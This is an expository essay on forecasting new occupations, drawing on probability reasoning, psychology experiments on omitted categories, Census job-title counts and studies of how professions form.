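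### One path and many

A simple calculation shows why a particular new job can be very unlikely while new jobs in general are not. Suppose a job can appear only if six developments all happen, such as free publishing tools, a willing payer and a way to measure audiences. Give each a 50 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole path is the product of these conditional probabilities:

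$$P(\text{path}) = \prod_{i=1}^{6} P(A_i \mid A_1, \dots, A_{i-1}) = 0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

A sensible forecaster who described this job perfectly would therefore have bet heavily against it.

Now suppose that 100 such jobs are possible, each with its own independent path. The chance that at least one of them appears is

$$1 - (1 - 0.5^6)^{100} \approx 79\%$$

Looking back, people marvel at how improbable it was that one or two particular jobs appeared, but they don't see the 98 or so other possible jobs that never did.

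The 79 percent figure rests on the strong assumption that the jobs arise independently. If all 100 jobs need the same three developments first, and only the last three are separate, no new job appears unless all the shared developments happen. The chance of at least one new job then falls to 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5 percent. The average number of new jobs is about 1.6 in both cases, but in the second it comes from a one-in-eight chance of a dozen or so jobs and a seven-in-eight chance of none. Jobs that all depend on cheap space travel fit this second case, and so, to some extent, did jobs that depended on widespread internet access.

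Substitutes raise a path's chance. Suppose each of the six developments has an equally good backup with its own independent 50 percent chance. Each step then succeeds 75 percent of the time, and the path's chance rises to 0.75<sup>6</sup>, or about 18 percent. Posting for pay had several such substitutes, so a forecaster who multiplied the chances of the exact steps in its history would have greatly underestimated its likelihood.

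The method is also easy to abuse. Someone who never gives any step more than 90 percent can reduce any forecast to 35 percent by dividing it into ten steps. The result is only as good as the conditional probabilities, which nobody can check for developments that happen once.

### The car that wouldn't start

People have trouble accounting for unlisted possibilities even when these are neither new nor improbable. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment about cars that fail to start, which they also describe in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They gave college students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the things that can go wrong, with six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each branch.

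One group saw the whole tree. The experimenters showed two other groups trees with three main branches removed, and warned them in the instructions that the listed categories probably did not cover every possibility.

| Cause of failure | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
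| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *Correct transfer to "all other problems"* | – | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

The last row adds the shares of the removed branches to the original 7.8 percent. In the first pruned group, "all other problems" should have grown by 39 percentage points but grew by about 6. In the second group, it should have grown by about 53 points but grew by 15.

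The students assigned the rest of the probability to the causes still on the page. Deleting the three removed branches from the full-tree answers and scaling up what is left to 100 percent gives 43.2 percent for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for everything else. The first pruned group's answers were almost the same, as if starters and ignitions never failed and nobody tampered with cars. The second group did somewhat better.

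Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6 percent. Sixteen saw the first pruned tree and gave it 21.5 percent, when they should have given it 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics transferred about 41 percent of the missing probability to that category and the students only 16 percent. The groups were small, however. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully.

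Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The first, availability, is that people fail to think of the missing causes. The second, ambiguity, is that they are unsure where a cause belongs, and might put a faulty ignition switch under "battery" because both are electrical. The third, credibility, is that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, in which case a low figure for "other" is a reasonable response to a misleading tree.

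The third explanation matters for lists of future jobs. Professional futurists don't have a good record of including the large occupations, but a reader who sees a futurist's list of twenty jobs may assume that an expert would not have left one out.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). Ordinary probability theory attaches a probability to an event, however anyone words it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions instead, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If $s(A)$ is the support for a description $A$ and $s(B)$ the support for its alternative, the judged probability of $A$ is

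$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

The main assumption is that listing the parts of a description, or "unpacking" it, generally increases its support.

For example, suppose a careers adviser judges whether a student will enter one of the occupations on a printed list. The list has a support of 60 and "some other occupation" has a support of 15, so the adviser gives the alternative a 20 percent chance. A colleague then mentions online sales, home energy and care for the elderly. If each of these has a support of 10, and all the remaining unlisted occupations together also have 10, the alternative's support rises to 40 and its chance doubles to 40 percent, even though the adviser has learned nothing about the student or the economy.

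Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50 percent on average. The others saw the same list plus appendicitis and two more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although together these covered the same cases as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31 percent with the shorter list and 16 percent with the longer one.

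Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In another test, 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. None of these is hard to think of, yet the average estimates for the four outcomes added up to 164 percent. The doctors gave extra weight to the outcome they were asked about. When there were only two possibilities, surviving the hospital stay or not, medical students' estimates added up to 99 percent.

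The wording can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues gave medical students a case of fever and headache and asked whether they would order a brain scan. Twenty percent said yes when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32 percent when it also mentioned several more serious causes. A student choosing a course from a list of promising occupations may be influenced in the same way.

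Later experiments showed limits to the theory. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which extra detail could make an event seem less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind. They attribute this to the longer description being harder to process. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which the probabilities people gave to all the possibilities added up to less than 100 percent.

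The examples used to describe a category also affect how likely people think it is. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes earlier work by Sloman and others in which people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". People seem to have considered these examples instead of more common diseases. The paper's own four experiments, with 1,115 participants, compared similar examples with varied ones. People gave a higher probability to an Italian businessman visiting "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city".

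So adding more entries to a list of future jobs won't necessarily make readers think harder about what is missing. A list of six jobs in space, for example, may only make them think about space. A list with one job each from entertainment, care, repair and crime would probably do more to remind them of what is missing.

In the car experiments, ignition failure was a familiar cause of trouble, and the experimenters could measure the error because they knew what they had removed. Job forecasters can't measure their error this way, because nobody knows which categories are missing from a list of the jobs of 2045. Forecasters probably neglect unknown categories at least as much as familiar ones, since unknown ones are even harder to bring to mind. But the experiments don't measure that neglect, so it would be wrong to use their percentages to correct job forecasts.

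### Putting a number on the remainder

Statisticians have a method for one version of the problem. The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime work on codes. Suppose you catch $n$ butterflies and $N_1$ of the species in your net appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species you haven't caught is

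$$\hat{P}(\text{unseen}) = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 randomly chosen workers for their job titles, and 40 titles occur only once. Each of the 40 workers with those titles would have given a new title if asked after the other 999. The chance that the next worker surveyed will have an unseen title is therefore about 4 percent. This estimate can be made without knowing what any of the unseen titles are.

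The Good–Turing estimate assumes random draws from a fixed population, in which the unseen categories already exist. A survey in 1995 could have estimated how many Americans held job titles missing from the sample. It might have turned up early web designers, and perhaps someone who flew remotely piloted aircraft. It could not have counted the people who would be making online videos for a living in 2015, because that job did not exist. Good–Turing can therefore help to find small niches that may grow, but not work that nobody does yet.

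Other models let the population expand. Tria and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, used an urn of coloured balls to represent Kauffman's adjacent possible. You draw a ball, note its colour, and return it with $\rho$ extra balls of the same colour, to represent popular things attracting imitators. If you have not drawn that colour before, you also add $\nu + 1$ balls in colours new to the urn. When $\nu$ is smaller than $\rho$, the number of different colours seen after $n$ draws grows roughly in proportion to $n^{\nu/\rho}$. If $\nu$ is half of $\rho$, four times as many draws produce twice as many colours. Tria and colleagues found growth of this general kind in the words of books, the songs people listen to and the pages that Wikipedia users edit.

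The model predicts how fast new colours appear but not which ones, so it can help forecast the number of new occupations but not their names or activities. It also partly answers Kauffman's doubt about probabilities. But a forecaster has to estimate $\nu$ and $\rho$ from the past, and a new technology could change them.

For jobs, a simpler approach is to take an old list of titles and measure what share of workers held titles not on it ten or twenty years later. The Census Bureau's index makes such counts possible. This approach assumes that new titles keep appearing at the same pace, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed set of titles. Four or five decades of data provide only four or five observations, so the forecaster should give a wide range.

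Economists have also studied how a reasonable person should revise their beliefs when they learn of a new possibility. In standard theory, new information eliminates possibilities, and the probabilities of the rest increase in proportion. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) derive a rule for the opposite case from some consistency conditions on people's choices. When a person learns of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones fall, but their ratios stay the same.

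A student who wants to work in promotion might give herself a 50 percent chance of ending up at an advertising agency, 30 percent at a magazine and 20 percent in television. If she then learns that video sites have begun to pay amateurs and gives that option a 10 percent chance, the rule lowers the other three to 45, 27 and 18 percent, which keeps them in the ratio 5:3:2. The rule doesn't determine whether the new option should get 10 percent, 1 percent or 40 percent.

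This student began by treating her list as complete. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) consider someone who suspects that it isn't, and who therefore gives some probability to discovering an outcome they can't yet describe and attaches a hopeful or fearful value to it. Two students could agree that there is a 15 percent chance of working in an occupation nobody has thought of, and one might choose a broad degree because of it while the other ignored it. Under the theory, both can be consistent, but the 15 percent has to come from somewhere else, such as the record of old lists.

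If a forecaster reserves 15 percent probability for unlisted work, a newly discovered job should normally take its probability from that reserve and leave the other jobs' probabilities unchanged. If paid video-making gets 10 percent, the reserve falls to 5. The students with the pruned fault trees instead treated their reserve, "all other problems," as roughly one more branch. Finding a new cause of car failure leaves one fewer to find, but a new occupation is also evidence that new occupations are appearing, and it may open niches for others. So after listing paid video-making, the forecaster has some reason to raise the reserve back above 5 percent.

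## Counts of new job titles since 1940

Economists first measured how much new work appeared in the past by counting the job titles added to the Census Bureau's index. They have recently been able to count the workers who hold those titles as well. For the same period, counting workers gives a little over half as much new work as counting titles.

### Estimating workers from titles

The Bureau adds a title to the index when enough survey answers fit none of the existing ones. It doesn't mark its additions, so researchers find them by comparing each edition with the one before. The economist Jeffrey Lin introduced this method in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011), and in 2024 Autor and colleagues applied it to the editions from 1930 to 2018.

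Many of the differences the researchers found between editions did not reflect new kinds of work. The Bureau rewords titles, changes the layout of the list and removes gendered forms such as "Key boy". The researchers used software to match similar titles across editions and went through the rest by hand. They also looked up the titles in Google's collection of digitised books. The typical new title entered the index in the decade when its use in books peaked, or in the decade before. A title can be added some time after people first do the job, as happened with aeroplane designers, but it is usually added before it goes out of fashion.

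The index doesn't say how many people hold each title, and public census data count workers only by broader occupation. Lin's method fills the gap by assuming that new titles have their proportionate share of the workers. If occupation $o$ employs $E_o$ people and has $T_o$ titles, of which $n_o$ are new, the imputed number of people in new work is

$$\frac{n_o}{T_o} \times E_o$$

Autor and colleagues give the example of an occupation with 200 titles, ten of them new. The method counts 5 percent of its workers as doing new work, which is 20,000 people if the occupation employs 400,000.

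The calculation treats every title as equally common. Suppose instead that each of the 190 old titles has 2,000 workers and each of the ten new ones has 400. Then 4,000 of the occupation's 384,000 workers, or about 1 percent, hold new titles, but the imputed share is still 5 percent.

The method can also underestimate the share of new work, because it counts old titles that hardly anyone still holds. The Bureau rarely deletes these titles, since somebody may still write one on a form.

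Using this method, Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. They also found that much of the new work between 1940 and 1980 was in factory and office jobs with middling pay. Since then, it has appeared mostly in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

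The researchers described the employment figures as approximate and tested the method on the 1940 census, for which they could read what people originally wrote. Occupations with a larger share of new titles had more workers in those titles, but the number rose less with the share than the method predicted, which was an early sign that imputation exaggerates.

### Reading what workers wrote

For their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues used confidential answers to the American Community Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks people to describe their work in their own words. The answers came from about 18 million workers aged 16 to 64, surveyed in 2011 and from 2014 to 2023. Software matched each answer to the closest index title in the same occupation, based on shared three-letter sequences. If the match was good enough and the title had entered the index after 1970, the researchers counted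 the worker as doing new work.

By this count, 18.3 percent of workers held job titles added since 1970. The share estimated by imputation is 32.8 percent.

| Occupational group | Share of titles that are new since 1970 | Share of workers who hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Transportation | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Managers | 29.8% | 20.9% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
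| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All groups | 32.8% | 18.3% |

The imputed figure is almost exact for technicians but six times too high for sales, presumably because most people in sales still write titles like "cashier" or "sales associate". It is too low for health services, where a few of the new titles must have become very common.

Imputed estimates of how new work is divided among the groups have a correlation of 0.91 with the direct count. Much of that agreement probably reflects the size of the groups, since a large group will tend to have a lot of new work by any method. For the proportion of each group's workers who hold new titles, the correlation is only 0.51.

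The direct count is conservative because the researchers required a closer match for new titles than for old ones. They also treated vague additions to the index, such as an unspecified "computer consultant", as old, because people who give such titles may not be doing new work. A sommelier who writes "server" as their job is counted as a server. The latest edition of the index is from 2018, so the count also misses newer titles. The true figure may therefore be somewhat above 18.3 percent, but the count would have to miss about one worker in seven for the imputed figure to be right.

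### No corrected figure for 1940

The estimate that 60 percent of workers are in titles added since 1940 relies on the same imputation, so it is probably too high as well. If it is overstated in the same proportion, the share would be about 33 percent, since 18.3 is 56 percent of 32.8.

There is no good reason to think the proportion is the same, because the error differs enormously between groups and the groups' sizes have changed. Titles from the 1940s have also had much longer than recent ones to gain or lose workers. In digitised books, use of a new title typically falls by 20 to 50 percent in the three to five decades after it enters the index.

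No one can yet count the older titles directly in modern surveys, because the Bureau revised its occupation codes so heavily between 1970 and 1980 that Autor and colleagues could not match recent answers to titles introduced in 1970 or earlier. If the direct count of titles added since 1970 is right, at least 18 percent of today's workers hold titles added since 1940, because those titles are also new since 1940. The proportion could be more than half, but imputation is not strong enough evidence to establish that.

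### The series by decade

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, used the data behind the 2024 study to calculate imputed shares for separate periods. The last column of the table adds direct counts for 1940 and 1950 from the 2026 study. These counts cover only workers the researchers could find in both censuses, so they are not fully representative.

| Year of employment | Titles added in | Imputed share | Direct count |
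|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1930s | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| 1950 | 1940s | 26.7% | 4.9% |
| 1990 | 1980s | 3.8% | – |
| 2000 | 1990s | 11.4% | – |
| 2018 | 2000–2018 | 9.9% | – |

The economy may have had little to do with the swings in the imputed column, which shows new work booming in the 1940s, nearly stopping in the 1980s and then tripling. The Bureau reorganised the index for the 1950 edition, which made many titles look new. It added few titles in 1990 and 2010, which Autor and colleagues attribute to administrative priorities. A title that became common in 1985 might not have entered the index until 2000, and would then have counted as new work of the 1990s.

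The estimated share of employment in new work depends heavily on the source of the job titles. For the earlier decades, Lin took new titles from a different government catalogue, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. According to Esposito and Zhang, he put the share at 8.5 percent for 1980, slightly less (8.2 percent) for 1990, and only 4.4 percent for 2000. His estimate falls by almost half between 1990 and 2000, while the other series triples.

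The table is another reason to distrust the 60 percent figure. In 1940 and 1950 the imputed shares were four or five times the direct counts, a much bigger gap than in recent data. Differences in the samples and in the treatment of vague titles explain some of the gap, but imputation seems to have overstated the shares most in the early years, which a count starting in 1940 depends on.

### Whether the amount is steady enough to forecast

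The direct counts look steadier. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers held titles added in the previous 20 years. The modern count covers titles added over roughly five decades, two and a half times as long. Multiplying 7.2 percent by 2.5 gives 18.0 percent, close to the 18.3 percent that the researchers found.

Autor and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the match, because employment in new titles is unlikely to grow steadily. A title may take 20 years to become common and then fade. They also matched the historical answers by meaning and the modern ones by spelling, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Two totals can also obscure large differences between decades. The direct count for titles added in the 1940s, for example, was more than double the count for the 1930s.

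Even so, the record is good enough for a rough forecast. Someone in 2018 could have used it to estimate what share of American workers in 2038 would hold titles not yet in the index. Both direct counts imply 7 or 8 percent. Two decades like the 1930s would give about 4 percent. Esposito and Zhang's imputed share of 20.1 percent for 1990 to 2018 gives a high estimate of about 14 percent over 20 years. A range of 4 to 14 percent is wide but still informative. It assumes that new titles will keep appearing for the same reasons as in the past, which AI may change.

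The same figures provide a check on the invented 1995 forecast that, by 2020, one American worker in ten would hold a title missing from the index in use in 1995. The share would be 9.5 percent at the average pace of the direct count, which makes the forecast nearly exact, but 18 percent at the imputed pace, which makes it too low by almost half.

### Patents as a predictor

New titles cluster in some occupations, and Autor and colleagues tried to explain the pattern. They compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. One was its list of titles in the Census index, which they took to describe what the occupation produces. The other was an official account of the tasks its workers perform.

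The researchers called a patent an augmentation innovation if it resembled an occupation's job titles, because it may extend what the occupation can offer. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. They called a patent an automation innovation if it resembled an occupation's tasks, because it may do the work itself. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine, for instance, matched mail handlers. One patent can be both, as with some inventions that gave computer scientists more to offer and also automated the work of billing clerks.

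An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation patents gained new titles about 2 percent faster over a decade. Automation patents made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for augmentation. This is striking because the same occupations tend to have many patents of both kinds.

The analysis could be circular. If "Solar photovoltaic electrician" is on the list of titles, solar patents will match that occupation partly because of the title they are used to predict. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with each decade's new titles removed from the lists, and got similar results.

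A correlation could also arise because a growing market attracts both inventors and workers. To isolate the effect of invention, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Breakthroughs in a field of technology led to more patents in that field two decades later. More ordinary patenting in one decade did not lead to more breakthroughs in the next, so the breakthroughs probably did not occur just because a field was already growing.

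The researchers then looked only at the part of each occupation's patenting that earlier breakthroughs predicted. Ten percent more augmentation patents still meant about 2 percent more new titles. The test assumes that a breakthrough affects new titles 20 years later only through the patents that follow it. This assumption could fail if, for example, the microprocessor also changed what students chose to learn. The effect was smaller after 1980 than before.

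A lag of two decades gives forecasters at most about ten years' warning, because the researchers identify a breakthrough partly by its resemblance to patents from the following ten years. Even then, the breakthrough indicates an occupation rather than a specific job title. Between 1980 and 2018, marketing specialists and promotion agents had more augmentation than automation relative to other occupations. A forecaster with those data might have expected new kinds of promotional work, but many of the patents date from after bloggers had begun to earn money.

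### Demand as a predictor

The number of new titles also depends on demand. Growing imports from China cut demand for the products of many American factories from the early 1990s, and occupations concentrated in the affected industries gained fewer new titles between 1990 and 2018. Autor and colleagues used other rich countries' imports from China instead of American imports, so that changes in American demand would not distort the result. They also checked the years from 1970 to 1990 and found no clear sign that the same occupations were already gaining fewer new titles.

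The effect of rising demand on new titles can be estimated from changes in the population's age. People of different ages buy different things, so a change in the number of old or young people shifts spending in a fairly predictable way. An occupation that gained 10 percent more demand from this source added new titles about 1.5 percent faster. The effect helps explain new titles among practical nurses, housekeepers and waiters, where patents explain little.

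This is the most useful result for forecasting jobs 20 years ahead. Nobody knows which inventions will matter in 2046, but almost everyone who will be over 70 that year is already past 50. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that care for the elderly will employ more people, some with job titles that don't exist yet.

Governments can create demand too. During the Second World War the United States paid for large factories, and Autor and colleagues compared counties that received one worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. In 1940 the two groups had almost the same share of workers in new titles. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties that received a factory, and 0.61 points higher within manufacturing. Because the shares were so close in 1940, it is more likely that the factories caused the difference. But the effect is small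 compared with the 7.2 percent of all workers who held new titles in 1950.

### What a forecast based on technology would miss

Futurists such as Talwar and Hancock tend to start from inventions. The job counts suggest that this approach overlooks most new work.

Autor and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to classify about 28,000 new titles by whether they came from technological change or from demand for more specific services. It labeled 55 percent as technological, and people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with 95 percent of its labels. But the technological titles had relatively few workers. In the modern survey, 18.3 percent of all workers had new titles, and 6.0 percent had technological ones. That is about a third of the workers with new titles, compared with 46 percent in 1950.

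A forecast based on technology would miss the most in services. More than half of health service workers hold titles added since 1970, but only 3 percent of those workers have a title that the model linked to technology. The share is 13 percent among managers in new titles and 80 percent in factories, where the forecast would do much better.

The missing titles include "Conference planner", "Drama therapist" and "Mental health aide". Someone in 1970 might have predicted these jobs by asking what richer and older people would want to buy, or which duties an employer might turn into a separate job, though no laboratory result would have suggested them.

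The labels are crude, since many jobs need both a technology and a new taste. Influencers need phones and video sites, but also viewers who want to watch a stranger get dressed and advertisers willing to pay for it. GPT-4o had to pick one explanation for each title, and the researchers counted its uncertain cases as non-technological, which somewhat lowers the share attributed to technology.

Among otherwise similar workers, people in technology-linked new titles earned about 4 percent more than people in old titles, while those in other new titles earned 1 percent more. The advantage was largest for the newest titles and had disappeared for those from the 1970s. A student who trains for one of these new jobs may therefore find that the extra pay has shrunk by mid-career, although the researchers cannot tell whether the older titles ever paid as well as the newest ones do now.

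### The 65 percent and 85 percent claims

Two much larger figures circulate in speeches about education. One is that 65 percent of children now starting school will work in jobs that don't yet exist. The literary scholar Cathy Davidson used a version of it in *Now You See It* (2011), and the World Economic Forum repeated it in *The Future of Jobs* (2016) as a "popular estimate". When the BBC radio programme *More or Less* looked for the original research in 2017, it found none.

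A 2017 report by the Institute for the Future for the computer company Dell estimated that around 85 percent of the jobs that "today's learners" would be doing in 2030 had not been invented yet. The figure was the judgement of experts at a workshop, not a calculation. Later versions of the claim often extend it to all jobs in 2030, including those of people who left school decades ago.

Both figures are far above anything in the record. A child who started school in 2016 will be in mid-career around 2050, 34 years later. Over the 48 years from 1970 to 2018, the index gained titles that 18 percent of workers now hold, or 33 percent by the more generous method.

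One can also ask how long it would take to reach 65 percent. Suppose that old titles lose the same proportion of their share of the workforce each year. On the imputed figures, their share fell to 40 percent in the 78 years from 1940 to 2018, so it would reach 35 percent after

$$78 \times \frac{\ln 0.35}{\ln 0.40} \approx 89 \text{ years}$$

In the direct count, 81.7 percent of workers were still in old job titles after 48 years, and the same calculation gives about 250 years. The assumption of constant decline is rough, but no plausible adjustment would shorten either estimate to the length of a childhood and half a career.

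In the modern survey, the share of workers in new titles differs by less than 1.5 percentage points between age groups. Past experience of new work makes a bigger difference. Of the people who held new titles in 1940, 19 percent also held one in 1950, compared with 7 percent of other workers.

If 85 percent of the jobs in 2030 had not been invented by 2017, as claimed, they would have to appear within 13 years. In 1950, about 5 percent of workers held titles that had emerged in the previous decade. Even the inflated estimate for the 1940s, 26.7 percent, is less than a third of the 85 percent claimed. With four years to go, the claim looks badly wrong. The three occupations that BLS now expects to grow fastest already existed in 2017.

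### New work under old titles

A defender of the 65 percent figure could reply that titles are the wrong thing to count. Esposito and Zhang point out that a lawyer or engineer can keep the same title while much of the work changes.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) compared the 2018 and 2022 versions of O\*NET, an American government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Of the occupations that had the same title and code in both versions, 46 percent had changes in at least some of their tasks. The occupations that changed most included hand packers, dietitians, and advertising and promotions managers.

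Nearly half of all occupations counted as changed after only four years, but one different task was enough. Some changes only moved a task between the core of a job and its margins. The people who maintain the database may also have been recording older changes or describing the same work better.

Differences in wording are a serious problem over longer periods. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, compared tasks from 1977 with tasks from 2018. Their data included "Counts bananas" and "Counts or weighs and bundles items". Software that measures similarity of meaning rated the two as only weakly related, so a simple comparison would have shown one task disappearing and another appearing. The researchers reviewed samples of matches by hand to learn how to recognise such cases.

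If a "job that doesn't exist yet" is one with any task missing from today's job descriptions, 65 percent of schoolchildren may well end up in one, and the figure might even be too low. But by that definition, many of their parents, who may still be called nurses or accountants, already have jobs that didn't exist when they were at school. The claim would then be no reason to expect unfamiliar occupations.

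A task that is new to one occupation may already exist in another. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon separate tasks new to the whole economy from tasks that have spread from one occupation to another, and find that occupations have come to share more of their tasks since 1977. Occupations that became less distinctive had slower wage growth, though other factors may explain this correlation.

Some of the influencer's work has probably spread into existing jobs. An estate agent who films flats for Instagram, or a dentist who posts videos to attract patients, makes short films and builds an audience as an influencer does. Neither would appear in a count of new titles, because they would still write "estate agent" and "dentist" on a census form.

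## How a set of tasks becomes a named occupation: field studies and job-text data

The estate agent and the influencer share many tasks, but only the influencer works in a new occupation. Sociologists have long studied why some tasks become separate occupations while others become part of existing jobs. More recently, researchers have searched job adverts and résumés for new occupations as they form, which might give forecasters some warning before the Census index lists their titles.

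### Wilensky's sequence

The sociologist Harold Wilensky doubted the popular idea that every occupation was turning into a profession. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of 18 occupations, from medicine and law to advertising and funeral direction. The established professions had typically developed in this order:

1. People begin to do the work full-time.
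2. They set up a training school, usually with links to a university.
3. They form a professional association.
4. They campaign for legal protection, such as a licence.
5. They adopt a formal code of ethics.

Newer occupations often departed from this order, which Wilensky attributed to the struggles for power and status in every line of work. He expected very few of them to gain the authority of medicine or law. Influencing, for example, has full-time practitioners and a trade body but requires no licence.

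The sequence is of limited use to a forecaster because it starts when people already do the work for a living. Wilensky's later comment in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980) is more helpful. He thought his most original point was about the kind of knowledge that lets an occupation keep outsiders from doing its work. This knowledge is neither so general that lay people already have it nor so narrow that somebody can easily program it. The best protected occupations combine knowledge from books with intuition acquired through years of supervised practice.

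### Abbott and the competition for tasks

Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that occupations compete for jurisdiction, his term for control of tasks, rather than each developing along its own path. A new technology can create tasks that no occupation controls, or weaken an occupation's control of its existing tasks, and neighbouring occupations then try to take them over. Psychotherapists, for example, took over some of the clergy's work, while lawyers and accountants reached a settlement over disputed tasks.

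*Evolving academic library specialities* (Cox and Corrall, 2013) explains that occupational groups compete for tasks in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. One group may win outright, two may divide the tasks, or one may end up working under the other. The winners can also pass work down, as librarians did when they wrote such clear rules for cataloguing that clerical staff could do much of it.

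To judge whether new tasks will become an occupation, a forecaster following Abbott would therefore study the occupations that already do similar work. When people began to post recommendations online, advertising agencies, magazines and photographers already did similar things, but none had a legal right to keep others out. Someone who had tried to earn a living by diagnosing strangers' illnesses online would soon have run into medical licensing laws.

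Abbott's theory is better at explaining such contests than at predicting their results. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of his book, concludes that the theory may show where groups will fight over tasks, but not who will win, because it involves many factors and has no formula for weighing them. Cox and Corrall also suspect that the theory's emphasis on competition fits less well now that employers encourage occupations to work together.

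### How service designers set themselves apart

Service designers help organisations improve services, such as how a clinic receives patients. In *How nascent occupations construct a mandate*, Fayard, Stigliani and Bechky (2017) studied how service designers tried to establish themselves as a separate occupation. A mandate here is an occupation's claim to decide how people should think about its work and carry it out.

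The designers could not base their claim on technical skill alone, because management consultants and market researchers also interviewed customers and advised companies. Fayard and colleagues looked at the designers' daily practices, which included shadowing customers and front-line staff, interviewing people where the service took place, and drawing "journey maps" of a user's experience. The designers argued that their values made these practices different from their competitors', and they called the values and practices together their ethos.

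This suggests that occupations are hard to forecast from lists of tasks. Much of what service designers do would have looked like market research on such a list. The designers themselves argued that the tasks belonged together and needed a certain kind of person. The study covers a group that had some success with this argument, so it can't show how often equally convinced groups fail.

### How librarians responded to search engines

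Librarianship was already a well-established occupation when search engines arrived. Nelson and Irwin (2014), in *Defining What We Do-All Over Again*, analysed 199 articles about the internet that American librarians had written for one another over 22 years. The articles show how librarians' attitudes changed as more than 70 search engines appeared between 1989 and 2011.

The University of Oregon's *Researcher*, a news release about the study, describes four stages. Librarians first dismissed internet search as a niche that would not spread. They then accepted it for simple questions but kept the job of interpreting the results. Next they offered their expertise to the search companies, but the companies proceeded without them. Finally they worked on tools for searching scholarly work, such as Google Scholar, and library collections. By then they saw themselves less as people who knew the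 answers and more as guides who connected readers with useful material.

Nelson and Irwin describe a "paradox of expertise" in which the people who knew most about finding information were slow to see how search engines would change their work. This is a problem for forecasters, who often consult such experts. BLS interviews experts when it projects occupations, and a librarian in the mid-1990s might have given it poor advice about search. But the articles record only the views of librarians who wrote for journals, and others may have noticed sooner.

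The internet also gave librarians new work. Cox and Corrall reviewed eight specialities in academic libraries, including digital librarians and managers of research data, most of them tied to new technology. Librarians also tried to take charge of "knowledge management", the organisation of what a company's staff know, but mostly failed.

### Why one technology has several outcomes

The web created the occupation of web developer, added specialities to librarianship, and made looking things up online a small part of almost every office job. Several conditions help explain why some web tasks became a new occupation while others became part of existing ones.

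Whether tasks become a separate job depends partly on how much of the work a single employer or market can bring together. A shop that needs five hours of social media work a week will probably give it to an assistant who has other duties. A chain of 60 such shops needs 300 hours a week, enough for eight full-time specialists. The same tasks could then make up eight new jobs instead of being part of 60 existing ones. The chain will hire the specialists only if their skill makes up for knowing less about each shop.

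Whether a set of tasks becomes a separate occupation also depends on how hard the work is to learn, as Wilensky's remark about knowledge implies. An office worker can learn to use a search engine in an afternoon, but building a website that takes payments requires much more training. It also depends on whether an existing occupation wants the tasks and can defend its claim to them. Librarians did not want internet search at first, and by the time they did, the search companies no longer needed them.

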